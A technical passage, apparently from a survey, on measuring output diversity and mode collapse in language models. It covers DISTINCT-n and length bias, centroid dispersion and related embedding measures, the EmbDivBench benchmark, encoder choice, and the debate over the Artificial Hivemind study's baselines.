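|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 16 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |

DISTINCT-1 mostly measures vocabulary size, and in a large group of outputs it is low for every model because all English text reuses words like "the". With n at 4 or 5, ordinary phrases seldom recur by chance, so a low score is good evidence of copied passages or templates. Bigrams lie in between, which is probably why so many studies report them. Averaging over several values of n, as Karouzos and colleagues do, gives a single number but makes it harder to tell whether a change came from vocabulary or from templates. Reporting DISTINCT-2 and DISTINCT-4 separately takes almost no extra work.

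### Comparing outputs of equal length

Because no correction is fully reliable, the better solution is to compare the same amount of text. The case for this is clearest in the work of Shaib and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*. They measured news articles, the first three sentences of those articles, human-written summaries, and summaries by six language models, using 500 articles from each of two news collections. One of their scores is the sum of DISTINCT-1 to DISTINCT-4, so its maximum is 4. Another is the compression ratio, meaning the size of the pooled text divided by its size after compression with the program gzip. Repetitive text compresses well, so a higher ratio means less variety. These are some of their results for the CNN/Daily Mail collection:

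| Text | Average length | Sum of DISTINCT-1 to 4 | Compression ratio | Compression ratio at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full articles | 452 | 2.64 | 2.62 | 2.27 |
| First three sentences | 76 | 3.04 | 2.37 | 2.27 |
| Human summaries | 52 | 3.16 | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4 summaries | 55 | 3.12 | 2.36 | 2.29 |
| StableLM summaries | 133 | 2.67 | 2.72 | 2.39 |

The full articles appear much less varied than their opening sentences and less varied than GPT-4's summaries. After Shaib and colleagues cut every text to the length of the shortest one for the same article, the gap between articles and openings disappeared, and the articles appeared slightly more varied than GPT-4's summaries. StableLM, the wordiest model, still looked more repetitive than GPT-4, so length explained only part of its low score.

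The procedure for comparing models on one prompt is to take the same number of answers from each model, cut every answer to the same number of tokens, pool each model's answers, and compute DISTINCT-n. The cut applies to each answer because cutting the pooled text at 5,000 tokens would keep fifty answers from a terse model and perhaps ten from a wordy one, and the smaller number of answers would raise the wordy model's score.

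Shaib and colleagues note that cutting texts hides repetition toward the end of long ones. Every new model with shorter outputs also forces a recalculation for all the others, which may be impossible if nobody kept the texts, so they consider cutting impractical for leaderboards. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) cuts all texts to one fixed length, which avoids the recalculation as long as later texts are at least that long. Openings are often the most formulaic part of a story or an email, so a score based on them alone may exaggerate the repetition in the whole text. Using a random stretch from each answer, and repeating the calculation for several draws, would reduce that problem.

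*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* plots the number of different words against the number of words read so far and fits a curve to each source, which avoids choosing a single length. The human curve rises much faster than the model curves. This is more convincing than comparing two ratios, because a reader can compare the sources at any length that both reach.

Another option is to control length when generating the text. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) found that stating a length limit in the prompt improved diversity scores substantially. The improvement may not reflect more varied content, since shorter answers score higher anyway. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* added a penalty to the training reward that kept the new model's stories about as long as the original model's. It used this approach rather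 than correcting the scores afterwards because there is no reliable way to correct an LLM judge's ratings for length. However, the paper notes that varied length can itself be a desirable kind of diversity.

Deshpande and colleagues suggest building a target length into the formula. Their score divides the number of different words by the total number of words plus the distance from the target. For a 300-word text with a target of 400, the divisor is 300 + 100 = 400. This replaces one length bias with another. For the Llama scripts, the correlation between score and length was −0.42 with a target of 100 words, 0.03 with a target of 275 and 0.91 with a target of 400. The score helps select individual texts of a desired length, but it can't detect repetition across responses because it scores each one separately.

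### Other measures of wording

Linguists have developed several type-token measures that are much less sensitive to length. Bestgen's *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts* compared ten measures on 411 essays by learners of English, checking whether each gave an essay the same score when it was shortened in different ways. The plain type-token ratio and three mathematical transformations of it did very badly. HD-D did best. It is the expected share of different words in a small random sample, typically 42 words, drawn without replacement from the text. *Corrections of Zipf's and Heaps' Laws Derived from Hapax Rate Models* (2023) sets out the mathematics of this kind of sampling, known as the urn model. Because HD-D samples the text's own words, it does not assume, as EAD does, that all words are equally likely.

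A second problem with HD-D and related measures is that their ranking of texts depends on the sample size. One text can be more varied than another in samples of 40 words and less varied in samples of 200. Bestgen found that this noticeably affected even the best measures.

The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) slides a window, often of 50 words, along the text and averages the proportion of distinct words across windows. Bestgen (2025), in *Estimating lexical diversity using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, accepts that MATTR controls for length but objects that words near the beginning and end of the text have less influence on the score because they fall into fewer windows.

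These measures have a more basic flaw for studying diversity collapse, which is that they barely respond to repeated answers. Suppose a model gives the same 200-word answer fifty times. Each word has the same relative frequency in the pool as in the single answer, so HD-D hardly changes. MATTR hardly changes either, because a 50-word window never contains the same passage from two copies. DISTINCT-2, by contrast, falls to about a fiftieth of its value for the single answer, since the total number of bigrams grows fifty-fold while the number of different ones barely grows. DISTINCT-n is sensitive to copying for the same reason it is sensitive to length, which is a strong reason to keep it and equalize the lengths instead of switching to a measure that is insensitive to both.

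Three other measures do respond to copying between outputs:

- **Self-BLEU** uses BLEU, a score that was designed to compare a machine translation with reference translations by counting shared n-grams. It treats the other outputs in the group as the references for each output, then averages. A higher score means less variety, so some papers, including *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, report one minus self-BLEU.
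- **Compression ratio** is very fast and needs no choice of n. However, gzip looks for repeats only within the previous 32 kilobytes, or about 5,000 English words, so it can miss copies that are far apart in a large pool.
- **Self-repetition** takes each 4-gram in an output and counts how many other outputs contain it. It adds up these counts, adds one, takes the logarithm, and averages over outputs. In the river example, the three identical answers each score log 3, or 1.10, and "time is a thief" scores 0, for an average of 0.82.

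Shaib and colleagues examined which of these scores are redundant. The compression ratio correlated moderately to highly with most of the n-gram scores, including the summed DISTINCT scores. It correlated only weakly with self-BLEU, and self-repetition correlated only moderately with the other scores. They recommend reporting the compression ratio, self-repetition and self-BLEU, along with text length. They also recommend a compression ratio computed on the words' parts of speech, which detects repeated sentence patterns and showed the most differences between human and model summaries.

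Self-BLEU is fast enough for fifty answers to a prompt but slow for large datasets, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of outputs. Shaib and colleagues estimated that self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores would take between 48 and 800 hours on a dataset of about 50,000 instructions.

The finding on redundancy calls for some caution because it comes from English news summaries, with one summary per article, and so concerns variety across prompts. The texts also differed greatly in length, which affects both the compression ratio and the DISTINCT scores and could explain part of their agreement. Still, both measures respond to repeated strings in a pooled text, so reporting both adds little to reporting one. Self-repetition is a better companion to DISTINCT-n because it counts only phrases that different outputs share, not repetition within a single output.

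## Computing centroid dispersion

Four lines that all compare time to flowing water can get the highest possible DISTINCT-2. An encoder trained on meaning should place them close together. Centroid dispersion measures how much a group varies in content by how closely the encoder places its members.

### The calculation

1. Run each of the n outputs through the same encoder, which returns one vector per output.
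2. Divide each vector by its own length, so that every vector has length 1.
3. Average the vectors coordinate by coordinate. The result is the centroid, c.
4. Find the squared distance from each vector to the centroid.
5. Average the n squared distances.

Step 2 removes differences in vector length, which may be unrelated to meaning. Without it, the vectors (1, 0) and (2, 0) would have a dispersion of 0.25 even though they point in the same direction. The centroid is not rescaled.

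Suppose an encoder assigns (1, 0) to each river and (0, 1) to the thief in the earlier group of three rivers and one thief. Real encoders would not put two metaphors for time at right angles, but the arithmetic is the same. The centroid is (0.75, 0.25). The squared distance to the centroid is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 for each river and 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125 for the thief.

dispersion = (3 × 0.125 + 1.125) / 4 = 0.375

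Unlike DISTINCT-n, centroid dispersion depends on how evenly the answers are spread. With these vectors, fifty answers split 49 to 1 between river and thief have a dispersion of 0.04, while fifty split 25 to 25 have a dispersion of 0.5.

### Two identities

On unit-length vectors, the dispersion depends only on the length of the centroid. For a single vector e,

|e − c|² = |e|² − 2 e·c + |c|² = 1 − 2 e·c + |c|²

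The average of e is c, so the average of e·c over the group is |c|². Averaging the whole expression therefore gives

dispersion = 1 − |c|²

In the example, |c|² is 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625, so the dispersion is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. If all outputs are identical, the centroid has length 1 and the dispersion is 0. As the outputs spread out, their vectors partly cancel and the centroid gets shorter, which raises the dispersion to a maximum of 1 when they cancel completely.

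A second identity connects centroid dispersion with the mean pairwise distance. |c|² is the average cosine similarity over all n² ordered pairs of outputs, including the n pairs that match an output with itself and have a cosine of 1. If s is the average cosine between different outputs, then

|c|² = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × s

dispersion = ((n − 1)/n) × (1 − s)

Since 1 − s is the mean pairwise distance,

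mean pairwise distance = (n/(n − 1)) × dispersion

The outputs in the example form six pairs, excluding each output paired with itself. Three pairs are identical and three are at distance 1, so the mean pairwise distance is 0.5, which is 4/3 of the centroid dispersion of 0.375. Schaeffer and colleagues made the same conversion for their groups of fifty metaphors, where a dispersion of 0.191 corresponds to an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.805.

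A study that reports both numbers for the same groups therefore reports one measurement twice. The identity can also save time in large pools. Comparing every pair among 10,000 texts takes about 50 million comparisons, while averaging the vectors gives the same answer in one pass.

### Other versions of the measure

Papers measure spread around a centroid in several ways, and the values are not interchangeable. The table shows five versions computed for the group of three rivers and one thief.

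| Version | Value | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared distance | 0.375 | Obeys both identities |
| Mean distance | 0.53 | Gives outlying outputs less weight |
| Mean cosine distance to the centroid | 0.21 | Equals 1 − \|c\| |
| 90th percentile of the cosine distances | 0.49 | Can jump when a few outputs change |
| Sum of L1 distances | 3.0 | Grows with the number of outputs |

The mean cosine distance and the mean squared distance rank groups identically because both depend only on the length of the centroid. The mean distance can rank them differently. For example, a group whose outputs all lie equally far from the centroid, with a mean squared distance of 0.30, has a mean distance of 0.55. It is less varied than the river group by mean squared distance but slightly more varied by mean distance.

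The percentile version comes from Cox and colleagues (2021), who studied how to get varied ideas from crowdworkers. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, call it Span (Centroid) and explain that Cox and colleagues chose the 90th percentile instead of the maximum to limit the influence of outliers. This is awkward for measuring mode collapse, where the rare answers are the ones of interest. If 46 of 50 answers are rivers and four are thieves, the span is 0.004, almost as low as for 50 identical answers. With six thieves, the span rises to 0.86, while the mean squared distance rises only from 0.15 to 0.21.

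#### The Radial Dispersion Score

In *Distance Is All You Need*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025) use the sum of L1 distances, which they call the Radial Dispersion Score. The L1 distance between two vectors is the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates. They designed the score to detect questions that a model has probably answered wrongly, assuming that its sampled answers vary more when it is uncertain. High dispersion is therefore a warning sign in their work, although users want it in responses to open-ended requests.

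The tests of the Radial Dispersion Score covered four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of science and mathematics questions. Each score's AUC is the chance that it is higher for a question the model got wrong than for one it got right, so guessing gives 50%. The Radial Dispersion Score averaged 78.9%. Mean squared centroid distance, included as a baseline under the name EigenEmbed, averaged 77.7%, more than any of the other eight baselines. The new score was ahead in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, usually by one or two percentage points.

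Nguyen and colleagues argue that their score is more sensitive to high uncertainty because it is never smaller than the mean squared distance and the gap widens as outputs spread out. That argument is weak, since their score is a sum and the baseline is an average. Multiplying any score by fifty would also widen the gap without helping to separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUC results are better evidence, and they show a small advantage for their score.

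The score has two drawbacks as a measure of variety. It doubles if every output in a group is duplicated, so comparisons require groups of equal size. It also depends on the orientation of the encoder's coordinate axes. Rotating all four vectors in the river example by 45 degrees lowers the score from 3.0 to 2.1, even though the angles between them don't change. The mean squared distance stays at 0.375.

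A weighted variant, which averaged 79.7%, multiplies each answer's distance by the probability the model gave that answer. This may help detect errors, but in a study of variety it would count likely answers twice, because they already appear more often in the sample.

### Small groups

Centroid dispersion measured in small groups is, on average, lower than the model's true dispersion, because each output pulls the centroid toward itself. Suppose a model answers "river" 80% of the time and "thief" 20%, again with vectors at right angles. Its true dispersion, over an unlimited number of answers, is 0.32. Groups of fifty average 0.314, but groups of five average 0.256.

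Multiplying by n/(n − 1) removes this bias and gives the mean pairwise distance. Studies that compare groups of different sizes should therefore report this distance. The correction doesn't remove chance variation, though. About a third of groups of five from this model contain only one of the two answers, and their score is 0 with or without the correction.

The mean pairwise distance has no such bias, so it does not tend to rise as a group grows and cannot show whether further sampling would bring new ideas. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) took random subsets of increasing size from pools of 150 model-written ideas. For each subset, they calculated the mean pairwise distance and an entropy that measures how widely and evenly the ideas fall into clusters. Only the entropy can be expected to rise as ideas are added.

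Ibrahim and colleagues also bootstrap their scores to get uncertainty intervals, recalculating each score many times on outputs drawn at random from the pool with replacement. Some outputs are drawn more than once and form pairs at distance zero, which multiplies the mean pairwise distance, averaged over the resamples, by (n − 1)/n. This lowers it by under 1% for their pools of 150, but would lower it by 10% for a group of ten.

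### Spread within and between groups

With squared distances, the total spread of several groups is also exactly the sum of the spread within the groups and the spread between them. This is why alpha and beta add up to gamma when every model contributes the same number of answers.

Let e be an output, g the centroid of its own group, and c the centroid of all outputs together. Then

|e − c|² = |e − g|² + |g − c|² + 2 (e − g)·(g − c)

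Within each group the differences e − g add up to zero, so the last term disappears from the average. What remains is

total dispersion = average dispersion within groups + average squared distance of the group centroids from c

When groups differ in size, both averages weight each group by its number of outputs.

Suppose model A wrote two of the four metaphors, both rivers, and model B wrote the other two, a river and a thief. A's dispersion is 0 and B's is 0.5, so the average within-model dispersion is 0.25. The two models' centroids, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), each lie at a squared distance of 0.125 from the common centroid, so the between-model part is 0.125. The two parts add up to 0.375, the same total as before. If B's centroid is first scaled to unit length, the between-model part becomes 0.146 and the sum is 0.396 instead of the correct 0.375. The other versions in the table do not add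 up in this way either.

The between-group part of the dispersion is biased upward in small samples, because centroids estimated from a few outputs differ by chance. For fifteen copies of one model with a true dispersion of 0.195, the measured between-group part averages 0.004 with fifty answers per copy and 0.036 with five. A reader could mistake the larger value for a real difference between models.

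### Groups that the measure cannot tell apart

A single number for spread contains no information about its shape. Consider two groups of four outputs in three dimensions:

- **Two clusters.** Two outputs have the vector (0.5, 0.87, 0) and two have (0.5, −0.87, 0), so the clusters lie 60 degrees to either side of the first axis.
- **Four directions.** The outputs have the vectors (0.5, 0.87, 0), (0.5, −0.87, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87).

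Both groups have the centroid (0.5, 0, 0), whose squared length is 0.25. Both therefore have a dispersion of 0.75, even though the first group contains two different answers and the second contains four.

The same thing can happen with a more realistic collapse. If 45 of 50 answers are identical and the other five share one unrelated idea, the dispersion is 0.18. It is also 0.18 if no two answers are identical but every pair has a cosine of about 0.82, as mild rephrasings might. Schaeffer and colleagues raise this problem with the average cosine of 0.8 that model answers typically show. In their metaphors about time, labels assigned by a language model showed one dominant comparison and a minority of different ones, a pattern the average cosine could not show.

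#### Effective rank and the Vendi score

Two other measures count the directions in which a group varies. To calculate **effective rank**, a program splits the variance of the vectors among perpendicular directions, so that the first direction takes as much of the variance as possible, the next takes as much as possible of the remainder, and so on. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the variance, then

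effective rank = exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …))

Variance shared equally among k directions gives an effective rank of k.

The **Vendi score**, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023, applies the same formula to the eigenvalues of the matrix of cosine similarities between all outputs, each divided by n. In practice, the difference is that the Vendi score does not subtract the centroid first. It equals 1 when all outputs are identical and n when all their embeddings are at right angles to one another, so it can be read as the effective number of different outputs.

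| Measure | Two clusters | Four directions |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid dispersion | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Effective rank | 1 | 2 |
| Vendi score | 1.75 | 2.95 |

Effective rank is 1 for two clusters because all the variation lies along the line between them.

Neither effective rank nor the Vendi score should replace centroid dispersion. Effective rank is particularly risky on its own because it depends only on how the variance is divided among directions, not on how much variance there is. For example, fifty near-copies that are all equally far apart, with a dispersion of 0.02, have an effective rank of 49, the highest possible for fifty outputs. Their Vendi score is 1.19, which correctly indicates that they are close to a single answer.

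Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real outputs. Of their twelve metaphor topics, time had the lowest dispersion within models, but it ranked first or second for variety on effective rank and a similar measure, the participation ratio. The answers stayed close to the metaphor of time as a river but differed from it slightly in many directions.

Effective rank also doesn't count ideas. Computed over all 750 answers to a topic, it averaged 43.7. Sorting the answers by core idea with a language model gave the equivalent of about 3.3 equally common ideas per topic, though the model could not classify a fifth of the answers.

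Plots of embeddings are also unreliable because the variance is spread over many directions. Papers often plot a group in two dimensions, using the two directions with the most variance. For these metaphors, those two directions contained only 25% to 41% of the variance, and it took between 60 and 110 directions to reach 90%. Clusters that overlap in such a plot may be well separated in the full space.

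### A benchmark of 21 embedding measures

Until recently, researchers chose among these measures mostly by habit. Su and colleagues built a benchmark, EmbDivBench, to test 21 of them against three components of diversity:

- **Variety** is the number of categories in a dataset.
- **Balance** is how evenly the items are distributed over the categories.
- **Disparity** is how different the categories are from one another.

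Each component has its own sequence of five datasets in which only that component changes. The variety sequence goes from 10 to 50 categories. The balance sequence has 50 categories throughout and goes from equal sizes to a split in which one category holds half the items and the next four together hold 30%. The disparity sequence also has 50 categories, but draws them from 10 to 50 broader domains, on the assumption that categories from different domains lie further apart. Every dataset has 10,000 items, and each sequence has five random versions.

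Half of the benchmark consists of artificial vectors drawn around chosen centers, and the other half consists of Wikipedia sentences categorized by article topic. Each measure's score is the rank correlation between its values and the true order of the five datasets in a sequence. One of the researchers checked 750 sentences and found that 18% had no visible connection to their topic. This adds noise to the Wikipedia half but affects all five datasets about equally.

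On the artificial vectors, six measures averaged at least 0.9 on every component with little variation between versions. They included the mean pairwise distance and the Vendi score, but not Span (Centroid). No measure reached that standard on the Wikipedia text. The benchmark groups the measures into four families by the kind of calculation. The table gives the best measure in each family on that text, with its average over the three components:

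| Measure | What it calculates | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Graph Entropy | How evenly each item's distances to the others are distributed | 0.88 |
| Cluster Inertia | Squared distances to the centroids of 200 clusters | 0.85 |
| Chamfer Distance | Average distance to the nearest other item | 0.82 |
| Vendi score | Effective number of different items | 0.77 |

Span (Centroid) belongs to the same family as Cluster Inertia, so its average was at most 0.85. The mean pairwise distance fell to about half its value on the artificial vectors.

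Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance, the most common choice. They recommend Graph Entropy for balance and as the best single measure, with the Vendi score as a much faster second choice. For variety, they recommend Chamfer Distance or MST Dispersion, the total length of the shortest network that connects all the items. They also recommend MST Dispersion for disparity, where it averaged 0.70 over three encoders, but they describe it as the best available option rather than a reliable one.

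The benchmark did not include mean squared centroid dispersion, but its recommendations also apply to this measure. For groups of equal size, it equals the mean pairwise distance multiplied by a constant, so the two measures rank the groups identically. All the datasets had 10,000 items, so centroid dispersion would have produced exactly the same correlations as mean pairwise distance. This is an inference from the identity, and Su and colleagues did not test it. The inference does not apply to the 90th-percentile span.

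#### What the advice means for mode collapse

Part of the reason for the weak results can be worked out by hand. If a group is spread evenly over k ideas at right angles to one another, its centroid dispersion is 1 − 1/k:

| Ideas | Centroid dispersion | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 50 |

The variety test uses 10 to 50 categories, a range in which dispersion can rise almost no further. Chance details, such as which topics happen to be close together, can then reverse the order. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) report a similar flattening in *emb-diversity*, a paper about a software package for these measures. They took 1,000 short news passages, then mixed in other sources while keeping the total the same. With two, three and four sources, the mean pairwise distance was 0.917, 0.941 and 0.952, while the Vendi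 score was 138, 179 and 203.

Mode collapse usually involves groups with only one, two or five ideas, which are the top rows of the table. Centroid dispersion changes a great deal across those rows, so the benchmark probably understates how useful it is for measuring collapse. It is still a poor way to compare two models that both produce many ideas.

The recommended Graph Entropy has the opposite weakness. Its formula divides each distance by the sum of that item's distances to the others, so shrinking every distance by the same factor leaves the score unchanged. Fifty near-copies at a distance of 0.02 from one another get the same Graph Entropy as fifty answers at a distance of 0.9. EmbDivBench doesn't test for this shrinkage, which is one of the main forms of collapse. Chamfer Distance is hard to interpret for a different reason, because it is 0 when 25 different answers each appear twice.

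Centroid dispersion and the Vendi score are a sensible pair of measures for a group of fifty answers. Centroid dispersion is easy to explain and splits exactly into parts, while the Vendi score can distinguish two clusters from four. Both take a fraction of a second to compute, but their values depend on the encoder.

### Choosing the encoder

The encoder determines which differences between outputs count toward dispersion. Values from two encoders are not comparable, since one may give most pairs of English texts a cosine near 0.7 and another a cosine near 0.3. Changing the encoder can even change how groups of outputs rank. When Su and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia test with other encoders, the mean pairwise distance was weak on both variety and balance with MiniLM, a small model, and reasonable on both with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. With E5, another large encoder, it was strong on balance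 but weak on variety.

A conclusion is safer if it holds with two unrelated encoders. Schaeffer and colleagues embedded their metaphors with one model from OpenAI and one from Google and got consistent results. Such agreement does not prove that the encoders measure meaning, because they can share the same faults. Schaeffer and colleagues cite research showing that a few dimensions can dominate cosine similarity, and that correcting for them brings it closer to human judgments. They also note that in Tevet and Berant's experiment with crowdworkers, all the neural measures did worse on the sets of replies in which wording varied equally, so part of their apparent sensitivity to content came from wording.

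A small test before the main study can reveal an unsuitable encoder. The test compares the dispersion of ten paraphrases of one acceptable answer with that of ten answers that differ in meaning, with both sets matched for length and tone. If the paraphrases don't have clearly lower dispersion, the encoder is unsuitable for that prompt.

#### Style and meaning

Most encoders in these studies represent meaning, but some represent style. Su and colleagues used the *emb-diversity* package to compare 826 essays by people with 826 by language models, one of each per question. They calculated the mean pairwise distance with a meaning encoder and with an encoder trained to represent style independently of content.

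| Encoder | Human essays | Model essays |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| Style | 0.348 | 0.089 |

The models' essays were much more uniform in style than the human essays. The two rows come from different encoders, so they cannot be compared. On the style encoder, Graph Entropy was less than 1% lower for the model essays than for the human essays, which is consistent with its insensitivity to overall shrinkage.

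Each group pools essays on hundreds of different questions, so a model that always gave the same essay for a given question could still score about 0.82. The first row therefore doesn't show that the models' ideas were as varied as people's.

In the Wikipedia test, measures that used the style encoder failed to track the variety of topics. Researchers who choose an encoder without checking what it represents could therefore mistake a collapse of style for a collapse of ideas, or miss a collapse of ideas.

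#### Long texts

Every encoder has a maximum input length, and many programs cut off the rest without warning. If the limit is 256 tokens, only about the first quarter of a 1,000-token story affects its embedding. Stories that all open in a lighthouse will therefore look nearly identical even if their plots later diverge, and a shared ending won't stop stories with varied openings from looking diverse.

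One solution is to use an encoder with a higher limit. Another, which Su and colleagues include in their package, is to split each text into chunks, embed the chunks separately and average their vectors. Averaging discards the order of events, so two stories with the same scenes in reverse order get almost the same vector.

Averaging also makes long texts look more alike. Suppose single chunks have a dispersion of 0.2 and the chunks of one text differ from the common centroid independently of each other. Averaging five chunks per text and scaling the result to unit length then lowers the dispersion to about 0.05. The drop is smaller in real stories, because the chunks of one story share characters and a setting. Centroid dispersion can still have a length bias much like that of DISTINCT-n, and for both measures it helps to compare texts of equal length divided into the same number of chunks.

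Little evidence shows which measures work best for long outputs. EmbDivBench uses single sentences of 100 to 300 characters, and Su and colleagues leave open whether their rankings hold for paragraphs or documents. Researchers who measure stories could embed a one-sentence summary of each plot instead of the full text, but the model that writes the summaries may make different plots sound alike.

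## Deciding whether a measured spread is low

Neither DISTINCT-n nor centroid dispersion has a fixed threshold for collapse. Suppose a model writes fifty metaphors that all begin "time is a" and each end in a different word. The group has 150 bigrams, of which 52 are different: "time is", "is a", and the fifty that join "a" to an ending. DISTINCT-2 is therefore about 0.35, and no group of fifty in that format can score higher. A researcher who expected a varied group to score near 1 would wrongly conclude that this one had collapsed.

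Centroid dispersion similarly depends on the prompt and the encoder, since answers on one topic lie fairly close together even if their ideas differ. The measured value needs a baseline, and there are four main candidates.

| Baseline | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to other prompts | Whether answers to one prompt have more in common than unrelated texts | Almost any on-topic answers do |
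| Different ideas answering the same prompt | How similar answers are when they share only the prompt | Someone has to decide what counts as a different idea |
| The base model | What post-training changed | The base model may be repetitive too, and some of its variety is error |
| Matched human answers | Whether a model offers less variety than people do | Genuine human answers are expensive and hard to verify |

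The right baseline depends on the claim. If a base model already compares time to a river in most of its answers, a post-trained model that does the same has lost no diversity, but it is still repetitive. The dispute over the Artificial Hivemind study shows how much the choice of baseline can change a conclusion.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They kept 37,426 short, harmless English requests to GPT-4 models. GPT-4o classed 26,070 of these as open-ended, meaning several different answers could be equally good. Examples include "Name one meaning of life" and "Write a May the 4th joke".

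They used 100 of these prompts to test more than 70 models, 25 of which the main paper covers. Each model answered each prompt fifty times. They embedded the answers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs in each group of fifty. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of the groups. For comparison, randomly paired answers from the whole collection had cosines between 0.1 and 0.2.

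They repeated the test with min-p sampling, which discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. This let them raise the temperature to 2.0. They reported that fewer pairs were extremely similar, but that 81% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.7 and 61% had one above 0.8.

Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a phone case. Jiang and colleagues also found that the fifty most similar answers to each prompt came from about eight of the 25 models on average. Rewording the request lowered the similarity only slightly. In a smaller experiment with 42 models, the average cosine was 0.82 between answers to the same wording and 0.78 between answers to different wordings of the same request.

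The study also collected 31,250 human judgments of answers, 25 for each item. Reward models, which score outputs during post-training, agreed less with these judgments when the answers were of similar quality. They might therefore give one of several equally good answers a higher score than the others, but the study did not test whether this causes repetition.

Jiang and colleagues concluded that each model repeats itself and, more seriously, that different models produce the same ideas. Combining several models may therefore add little variety, and people who constantly read their text may come to think more alike. Jiang and colleagues did not claim to have found the cause, and they acknowledged that embeddings may miss some creative variation.

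Some of the similarity comes from prompts that allow few reasonable answers. One of the dataset's open-ended examples asks for a paraphrase of a sentence about an internet domain, and all correct answers must mean the same thing. When crowdworkers estimated how many reasonable answers each of 100 prompts allowed, 19% of their ratings were "fewer than 3" and 35% were "more than 20". Narrow prompts are not the main explanation, though, because the average cosine similarity was still 0.80 for prompts that at least one rater rated "more than 20", compared with 0.84 for the rest.

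### Different ideas under the same prompt

Schaeffer and colleagues objected to using randomly paired answers as the baseline, because most such pairs respond to different prompts, such as a request to introduce an invented religion and a question about doubling the oxygen in the air. Any two people who answered the same prompt and stayed on topic would give more similar answers. They proposed instead comparing answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor for time.

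The analysis used answers from 43 openly available models, supplied by the original authors, and covered 50 of the 100 prompts. It identified pairs of answers with different ideas in two ways. First, a clustering algorithm grouped each prompt's answers by their embeddings, and the analysis kept pairs from different clusters. The algorithm gave unusable results on 34 prompts, so the analysis used a second algorithm there, set to produce five clusters. Setting it to three or eight barely changed the median cosine. Second, the language model Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each of 15 prompts and assigned each answer to one core idea, without using embeddings.

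| Pairs of answers | Median cosine | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (language-model labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, same model, min-p sampling (original study) | – | 81% | 61% |

A cosine of 0.8 is very unusual for answers to different prompts but common for different ideas under one prompt. Fifty answers to different prompts, with an average cosine of 0.11, have a centroid dispersion of 0.87. Fifty answers to one prompt, with an average cosine of 0.70, have a dispersion of 0.29, and the 0.8 threshold corresponds to 0.20. Most of the gap between the 0.87 baseline and the threshold therefore comes from answering the same prompt.

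The useful range of the average cosine is narrow, so a small change in the average can correspond to a large change in the number of ideas. Suppose that pairs of outputs have a cosine of 0.90 when they share an idea and 0.70 when they don't. The average is then 0.80 with two equally common ideas and 0.72 with ten, and it approaches 0.70 as the number of ideas grows.

The scale also varies by prompt. When answers were clustered, the typical cosine between different ideas ranged from 0.26 for one prompt to 0.90 for another. An average cosine of 0.8 between a model's answers would be strong evidence of repetition on the first prompt but no evidence on the second, so a single threshold cannot work for all prompts. It is fairer to estimate how similar different ideas are for each prompt and compare the model's answers with that estimate.

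Even for a single prompt, cosine is only a modest guide to whether two answers share an idea. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this with the AUC, which here is the chance that a pair sharing an idea has a higher cosine than a pair that does not. The median AUC over the 15 labeled prompts was 0.73, where guessing would give 0.5. It was 0.78 with clusters, but that figure is partly circular because the clusters come from the same embeddings.

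*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with human judges. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers to prompts from the same dataset, with three ratings for each pair. Cosine similarity from a newer encoder had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of similarity in meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same encoder raised the correlation to 0.61. One pair had a cosine of 0.85, but the raters gave it 3 out of 5 for similarity in meaning and 1 out of 5 for similarity in form.

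### What remains of the finding

Schaeffer and colleagues, using mostly newer models, found an average within-model cosine of 0.805, which is in line with the original report and supports the basic measurement. In the original study, same-prompt pairs also exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so the similarity goes beyond the effect of sharing a prompt.

That ratio is a rough estimate. The different-idea pairs came from a pool of 43 models, so most of them combine answers from two different models, while the 61% describes answers by one model. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences in style between models. The 61% could also be either a share of pairs, as the original text states, or a share of prompts whose average exceeds 0.8, as the accompanying chart appears to show.

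Any group of answers that repeats some ideas will be more similar than a baseline made only of different ideas. This would be true of answers from fifty people if several of them thought of a river. The comparison can therefore show that answers repeat ideas, but not that they do so more than they should.

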